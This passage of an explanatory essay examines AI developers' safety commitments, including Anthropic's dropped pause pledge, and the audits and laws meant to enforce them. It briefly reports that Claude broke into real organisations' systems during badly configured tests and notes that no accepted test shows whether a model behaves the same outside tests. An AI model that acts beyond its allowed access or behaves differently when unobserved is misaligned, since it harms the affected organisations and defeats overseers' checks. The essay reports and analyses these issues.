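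The experience of AI companies supports both sides. Anthropic's staff had to justify loosening a filter after the company had publicly explained its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power gave Jan Leike and others grounds for complaint, but the team reportedly never got what it was owed. Aspirational talk therefore seems to have much more effect when someone inside the company can delay or block a conflicting decision than when critics can only complain afterward.

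### When the danger may come first

The timing argument is that waiting has its own risks, because models often improve faster than researchers can study them. A company that makes no commitment until a safeguard is proven may already have a dangerous model by then.

Johnson discusses an older version of this problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until many people use it, but by then the technology is hard to change. She thinks Collingridge overstated how hard it is to change, since regulation changed cars enormously decades after they became common. That is somewhat reassuring for slow harms such as biased lending, which a company can correct later, but much less so for a harm that happens once and can't be reversed, such as the release of an engineered virus.

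A simple calculation shows when acting early makes sense. Let p be the chance that the danger arrives before a proven safeguard, L the harm it would do, r the share of that harm an unproven safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of introducing the safeguard now. Acting early is worthwhile on average if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose that the probability of harm, p, is 10%, the size of the harm, L, is 1,000 units, and the cost of the safeguard, C, is 20 (invented figures). If the share of harm the safeguard prevents, r, is 30%, the expected benefit is 30, which is more than the safeguard costs. If r is only 10%, the expected benefit is 10, and the company should spend its money on something else. The company doesn't need to know r exactly, but it does need a reason to think r is above 20%, where the benefit equals the cost.

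Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to introduce its level 3 protections fits this argument well. The company couldn't prove that its models were dangerous, but it had working filters and some evidence of what they could stop. Its promise of level 4 protections is different because nobody has defined those protections, so there is no value of r to put into the calculation. At most, the promise gave Anthropic a reason to define them.

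An undefined safeguard can also do harm if people mistake it for protection. thezvi quotes a critic who said that Anthropic's first policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear, and pointed to the company's commitment that by the time it reached level 3, it would work out the conditions for pausing after that level. Anthropic reached level 3, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined its level 4 standards.

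A policy researcher quoted by thezvi says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary pledges when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this, particularly the claim about regulation. But he agreed that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be, and said that this deserved criticism. If the promises reassured people who would otherwise have pressed for stronger protection, the loss of that protection counts against committing early.

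A company can keep most of the benefit of committing early by saying which safeguards exist, which are still being researched, and what it will do if the research fails. The promise will be less reassuring, but outsiders can better judge how far to rely on it.

### Competition and the three options

The competition argument supports relaxing a promise to pause, and it has these premises:

1. A company that pauses alone will fall behind.
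2. The companies that overtake it will be less careful.
3. A careful company does more for safety at the front of the field than it could from behind, through its research and its influence.

If these claims are true, a company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued this when the company dropped its pledge, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

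The first premise is plausible for a long pause, since the leading developers are close together, but weaker for a short one. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November 2026, is a small test of how far a company falls behind when it pauses.

The second premise depends on facts the company may not know. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, and gives this as a reason for Anthropic not to tie its commitments to theirs. The same uncertainty should make Anthropic less confident that whoever overtakes it would be more dangerous.

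Companies have an interest in believing the third premise. There is evidence for it, since Anthropic's research has produced useful safeguards and other companies have copied some of its practices. But leading the field also pressures competitors to move faster. Whether Anthropic's position as a leader reduces risk overall depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

Even if each premise is true for one company, the argument leaves some of the risk unaccounted for when every company uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first company to release a dangerous model creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that each further release adds one percentage point. If five companies release such models, the total risk is 14%. But each company can say that the other four would have released theirs anyway, so its own release added only one point. Together they accept responsibility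 for only five of the 14 points.

In older versions of its policy, Anthropic tried to confine this reasoning to an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its revisions. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, it could do so if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 made the exception the default, so Anthropic adopts the stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

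Williams and Freund describe three options that Anthropic had if it could not put adequate safeguards in place:

- **Keep the pledge and pause.** Anthropic would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- **Keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause.** Anthropic could continue, but it would have an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.
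- **Drop the pledge openly.** Anthropic would explain its reasons and introduce other measures to compensate.

They prefer the third because they think being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. They initially reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to value the roadmap and the Risk Reports, particularly because the reports cover models that only Anthropic's staff use.

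They still have serious concerns. Under the old pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have hurt Anthropic's reputation more, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk while defending the release won't have the same effect. They also think that if the problem is competition, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. METR's Chris Painter, whom thezvi quotes, adds that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

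The three options leave out at least two others. Anthropic could have kept its promise unconditional for the parts it could control. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could also have promised to pause if named competitors did the same. Karnofsky doubts this would work because he thinks some competitors would treat any pause as an opportunity. Other leading developers have since expressed support for the option of a joint pause, so his judgement may be out of date.

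thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the pledge, but objects that little remains that binds the company: there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". A voluntary commitment has no court behind it, so the main penalty for breaking one is that people get angry and stop trusting the company. Karnofsky cites that kind of reaction as a reason to avoid rigid commitments. To thezvi, it was the enforcement mechanism, and a company that teaches people not to expect firm promises also removes the cost of breaking them.

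This objection is strong, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept the old pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took much the same view in an exchange that thezvi quotes. He said that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. thezvi has promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. A six-week delay is probably too short to settle the matter, but a longer one might settle it.

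### Promising against the evidence

A company that promises a safeguard it may never manage to build could seem dishonest if it doubts it will succeed, or deluded if it is confident. The philosopher Berislav Marušić (2013) examines this problem for individuals in *Promising Against the Evidence*. A couple who promise to stay together for life know that many marriages end in divorce, and a smoker who promises to quit knows that many people relapse.

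Marušić argues that a smoker who makes such a promise can be both sincere and rational. Quitting is largely up to the smoker, who can decide whether to do it and doesn't have to predict the outcome from statistics as an observer would. If quitting is important enough, the smoker's reasons for doing it can make it reasonable to believe they will succeed.

On this view, a company can sincerely promise to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety, even if other companies have broken similar promises, because it controls its own computers. It can't promise a scientific discovery in the same way, because the methods may not work however determined it is. Anthropic can sincerely set a goal of using interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027 and promise to work hard on it, but it should base any prediction of success on evidence.

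A promise to pause unless safeguards are ready combines an outcome the firm can't guarantee with an action it can take. Anthropic had no control over whether anyone could find a way to protect its models from state-backed attackers, but it could always stop training them. Its original promise was therefore sincere if the company was prepared to stop, however difficult the safeguard was.

Sincerity is harder to judge in a company than in a smoker, because the people in a company may intend different things. thezvi reports Habryka's claim that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, while Karnofsky had consistently described a weaker commitment. The employees and Karnofsky could both have been sincere. A company could prevent this confusion by stating in the policy who can release it from a promise, on what grounds, and how much notice it will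 give.

A company's resolve may justify its own confidence that it will keep a promise, but outsiders need other evidence. An insurer would look at relapse rates even if a smoker were determined to quit. Investors, employees and governments should likewise judge a promise by the company's record and by what the company would lose by breaking it, even if they believe its leaders are sincere.

### When each argument holds

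The forcing argument holds when the people doing the work think the target is feasible, when success is measured by a test that can be failed, and when failure has consequences for the company. Anthropic's goal of surpassing the outside testers in its bug bounty met the first two conditions. The Clean Air Act met the last two, and its interim limits helped when the original deadline proved unrealistic.

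The argument that early commitments set an example holds for practices that competitors and lawmakers can see working. If a safeguard exists only on paper, the example will probably just lead to more written commitments.

The timing argument justifies using a defined safeguard before anyone has proved that it is necessary or fully effective, if the possible harm is severe and there is some evidence that the safeguard helps. It also justifies announcing a research goal, as long as nobody presents the goal as a safeguard.

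The competition argument holds only if competitors are close behind and less careful, and a company that makes it should publish its evidence for both. The argument is more convincing if the company also states what would make it stop even if its competitors continued, and supports a rule requiring them to stop as well.

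## Audits and legal duties that depend on missing standards

Regulators can enforce a rule only if they can tell whether a company has followed it. This usually takes a chain of five links:

1. A legal requirement, such as a duty to prevent unfair bias in a credit model.
2. A technical standard, which is an agreed document that turns the requirement into something a tester can measure.
3. A test that produces the measurement.
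4. An auditor who runs the test or checks the company's own results.
5. A sanction for failing.

The American Clean Air Act had all five links for car emissions. Laws on AI usually have only the first and the last. Without a standard, each company or auditor has to decide what counts as compliance, so two of them can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

### European duties that had to wait for standards

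The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include models that score people's credit, but not models that detect financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The supplier of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify a bias metric or a minimum level of accuracy.

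EU law leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Companies don't have to use them, but the law presumes that a company following one has met the matching requirement. A company that uses its own method has to persuade the regulator that the method is good enough. Standards matter even more because most suppliers of high-risk systems, including credit models, assess their own compliance. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

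In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. A bank with an impact ratio of 0.85 would then have had a legal duty to address bias but no agreed way to tell whether it had done enough.

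The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, and says that work on the standards continues. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the Omnibus was in force on July 29, four days before the original start date.

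The delay was mainly meant to give companies access to standards, common specifications and guidelines before they had to comply. The Commission had first proposed tying the start date to these documents. Under that plan, according to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, stand-alone systems would have had to comply within six months of the Commission declaring that adequate tools existed. The latest possible date was December 2, 2027, which the final law makes the fixed date.

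Fixed dates are easier to plan for and give companies less reason to slow down the standards committees, on which many of them sit. But the duties will now begin on schedule even if the standards are late again, so the bank could face the same problem in December 2027.

Digital rights groups opposed the delay because people denied a loan or a job by these systems must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Some may wait longer, because the Act covers systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. The critics have a strong point about duties that don't depend on a new measuring technique. A bank can keep records and let an employee overrule its model without waiting for a standard. The EU could have started those duties in 2026 and postponed only the others, though companies would then have had to comply in two stages.

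The new standards may also settle less than companies hope. A committee can't standardise a method that researchers haven't developed, and it can't prove that one fairness metric is correct. Its standard might only require the bank to choose a metric, explain the choice and document the result. That would make the bank's work easier to audit, but the bank would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

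According to Orrick, the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A company that has had to estimate applicants' ethnicity may be able to use actual records in more cases, which would make its bias measurements more reliable.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City regulated automated hiring tools without waiting for a standards body. Since 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with these tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

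City rules set out the calculation. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor computes an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the tool only scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for all candidates. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

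An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed. In an invented example, a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But the employer interviews only the 40 candidates with the highest scores, and 30 of them are men. Women therefore get interviews at a third of the rate for men, and the published audit does not show this.

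Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied and can keep using the tool, although it might still face a claim under anti-discrimination law. Candidates and regulators therefore have to interpret the published ratio themselves.

Few employers seem to have published even that. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law.

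The city agency responsible for enforcement had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one.

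A newsletter from the Comptroller, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An inspector who starts from published audits will catch employers whose reports contain mistakes but miss those that have published nothing. The fines don't correct for this, since a first violation costs at most $500, and an employer with a poor ratio might reasonably decide that it is safer not to disclose it.

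Local Law 144 therefore has an audit requirement, a formula and auditors, but no pass mark and very weak enforcement. More inspections would fix the enforcement, but without a pass mark, a regulator that forced every employer to publish its audit results would still not know which tools to ban.

### What a process certificate attests

Companies that want outside approval of their AI work often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI.

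Before awarding a certificate, an accredited auditor reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the documents. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, check its own work, and correct failures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

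An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a firm's AI management system meets the standard, but the standard sets no acceptable approval gap or failure rate, so the certificate doesn't show that any model is fair or safe. A lender that assesses bias, records that one group's approval rate is 0.75 times another's, and accepts this under its own criteria could keep its certificate.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that its management system had been certified. In 2026, it discovered that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. These two facts are compatible, because a good management system helps a company investigate such incidents, as Anthropic did, but can't guarantee that no one will misconfigure a test.

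Some standards bodies recognise that certifying AI systems themselves requires more than a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Eswatini's national standards body is setting up an AI centre that plans to draw on that standard. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that any certification services will depend on validated assessment methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation.

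### New auditors for frontier developers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of the most advanced models. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. From January 1, 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

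The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, sets out how the audit works:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has to publish under the law.
- The report covers whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations, and its internal controls.
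- The developer publishes the report within 30 days, but can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

These rules protect the auditor's independence reasonably well, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The bill also requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have long had such standards, which cover matters like gathering evidence and avoiding conflicts of interest, and they also have accounting rules to check a company's figures against. Auditors of frontier developers have no equivalent rules for deciding whether a capability threshold is low enough or a safeguard strong enough.

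The bill avoids this difficulty by requiring each developer to publish and follow its own framework, which must describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and several other topics. The auditor checks whether the framework covers these topics and whether the developer followed it, so a developer that promised weak safeguards and put them in place would pass.

A yearly audit can also fall far behind the models. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. An auditor can still establish whether a developer followed its procedures months earlier, but a judgement from that time that the developer's safeguards were adequate may be of little use to regulators assessing the current model.

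California has regulated AI auditors but hasn't required AI audits. AB 1405, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, requires anyone who carries out a covered AI audit from January 1, 2029 to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must describe their services and procedures, can't evaluate their own earlier work, and can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Registration helps customers identify auditors and complain about bad ones, but it doesn't validate the auditors' tests.

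A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier for auditors who show expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying suitable metrics and methods. The state has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria, and the tier's rigour will depend heavily on whether they require evidence that a method works. Auditors may reuse earlier work, including work done for ISO/IEC 42001, after analysing the gaps. This will save money, but the resulting audit could have the same limitations as a process certificate while sounding more demanding.

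If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that its developer had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could therefore gain some legal protection from an audit before anyone has agreed what a good one involves.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored AB 1405, said the state can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". The law brings in an outside auditor, but the auditor must report, among other things, whether the company followed internal safety standards that the company itself wrote.

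An earlier version of SB 813 defined audits more broadly. The California State Assembly's analysis of that version describes two kinds of audit: a check of compliance with state law, and an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". Mondaq's definition of a covered audit under the enacted laws mentions only controls needed to comply with state law.

Australia has also announced a legal duty before settling its details. In November 2026, its government said it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and would create a regulator to enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet decided the definitions, thresholds and penalties.

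### A standards body run by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may try to write the missing standards themselves. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

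The plans would fill several gaps. 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. In September, the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to others, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

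The companies are modelling SAFA on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A federal agency supervises FINRA, most brokers have to join, and it can fine members or bar them from the business. SAFA would lack these features. As a voluntary body, it could expel a developer, but the developer could still release models.

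Membership is already a problem. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to join the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear the standards would shut out competitors. Standards written by three leading developers could well favour practices that only large companies can afford. But these developers know more than almost anyone about which tests are feasible, and a published standard would at least give outsiders something definite to criticise.

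### What an auditor can check today

An auditor can do useful work before new standards exist. The table separates claims an auditor can check now from claims that have no accepted test.

| Claim | What an auditor can examine | Is there an accepted test? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests in its framework on time | Test records and dates | Yes |
| Its misuse filters were on for every customer without an exemption | Settings and change logs | Yes |
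| A hiring tool's impact ratio is 0.85 | Decisions by group | Yes, but no pass mark in Local Law 144 |
| The filters keep the risk of a biological attack acceptably low | Attack results, uplift studies | No |
| The model behaves the same outside tests | Incident records, samples of real use | No |
| A general-purpose model treats everyone fairly | Results for particular uses | No |

Checks like those in the first two rows can find real failures, such as the late and incomplete tests in Anthropic's first year under its safety policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's current policy provides for a yearly third-party review of whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments.

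For the last three rows, an expert can still review the developer's evidence and reasoning, as METR has done for Anthropic. This can expose a weak argument, but an equally competent reviewer might disagree. A company could mislead readers by presenting a procedural audit as if it settled these questions. "An independent auditor confirmed that we followed our safety framework" is a claim about the company's conduct, but many readers will take it as a claim about the model. The signatories of the White House Accord could run into this problem early, since they agreed to hire auditors before their own minimum standards were due.

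### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Laws that rely on companies' own frameworks do have one clear advantage: they turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty without waiting for a standard. California was first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
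2. It must comply with that framework.
3. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.
4. If it breaks these rules, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The Illinois law shares a basic template with New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law adds a yearly audit. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

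If a developer's framework promises to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons before release, a developer that skips the test could now face a penalty as well as the bad publicity that was the main risk before these laws. But if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have to prove that what the developer did was inappropriate, which is hard without a standard.

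In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring them only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A definite test for that kind of autonomy would have made the accusation much easier to confirm or dismiss.

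### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

If a company can be penalised only for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less. These laws allow this because they set no minimum safeguards. A developer can also change its framework. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that expects to miss a requirement in its framework can remove it first, as long as it publishes the material change and a justification within 30 days.

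Anthropic is the best test of whether this happens. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped the voluntary policy's pledge to pause.

Anthropic's change seems to have had a cause other than SB 53, although the timing fits the theory that the law made the company more cautious. Karnofsky began pushing for the change seven months before SB 53 became law, mainly because of competition and safeguards that nobody knew how to build. Other developers weakened their pledges too. The penalty also seems too small to explain such a large change, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold. Lawsuits and reputational damage could cost a company far more, but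 companies already faced those risks before SB 53.

The separate framework may matter more for future promises. With two documents, a company's lawyers can keep the enforceable one modest while its researchers set ambitious goals in the other. Readers can then see which promises the company is prepared to defend in court, but they are worse off if the company advertises the ambitious document and regulators can enforce only the modest one.

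Even as a separate document, the voluntary policy is still subject to some legal limits. The Illinois bill bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could therefore be liable for claiming in its voluntary policy to have a safeguard that it didn't have, but probably not for missing a goal that it had clearly labelled as non-binding.

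The laws may also have led companies to disclose more. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports are broadly consistent with what developers are already expected to report to regulators under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic publishes its reports, so its voluntary policy adds to the legal minimum in this area.

One company's documents can't show whether the laws led developers to replace definite promises with vague ones. A better test would compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, before and after the laws took effect. If only the larger ones made that change, the laws would be the likely cause. But with about a dozen frameworks published worldwide, there may be too few companies near the threshold to compare.
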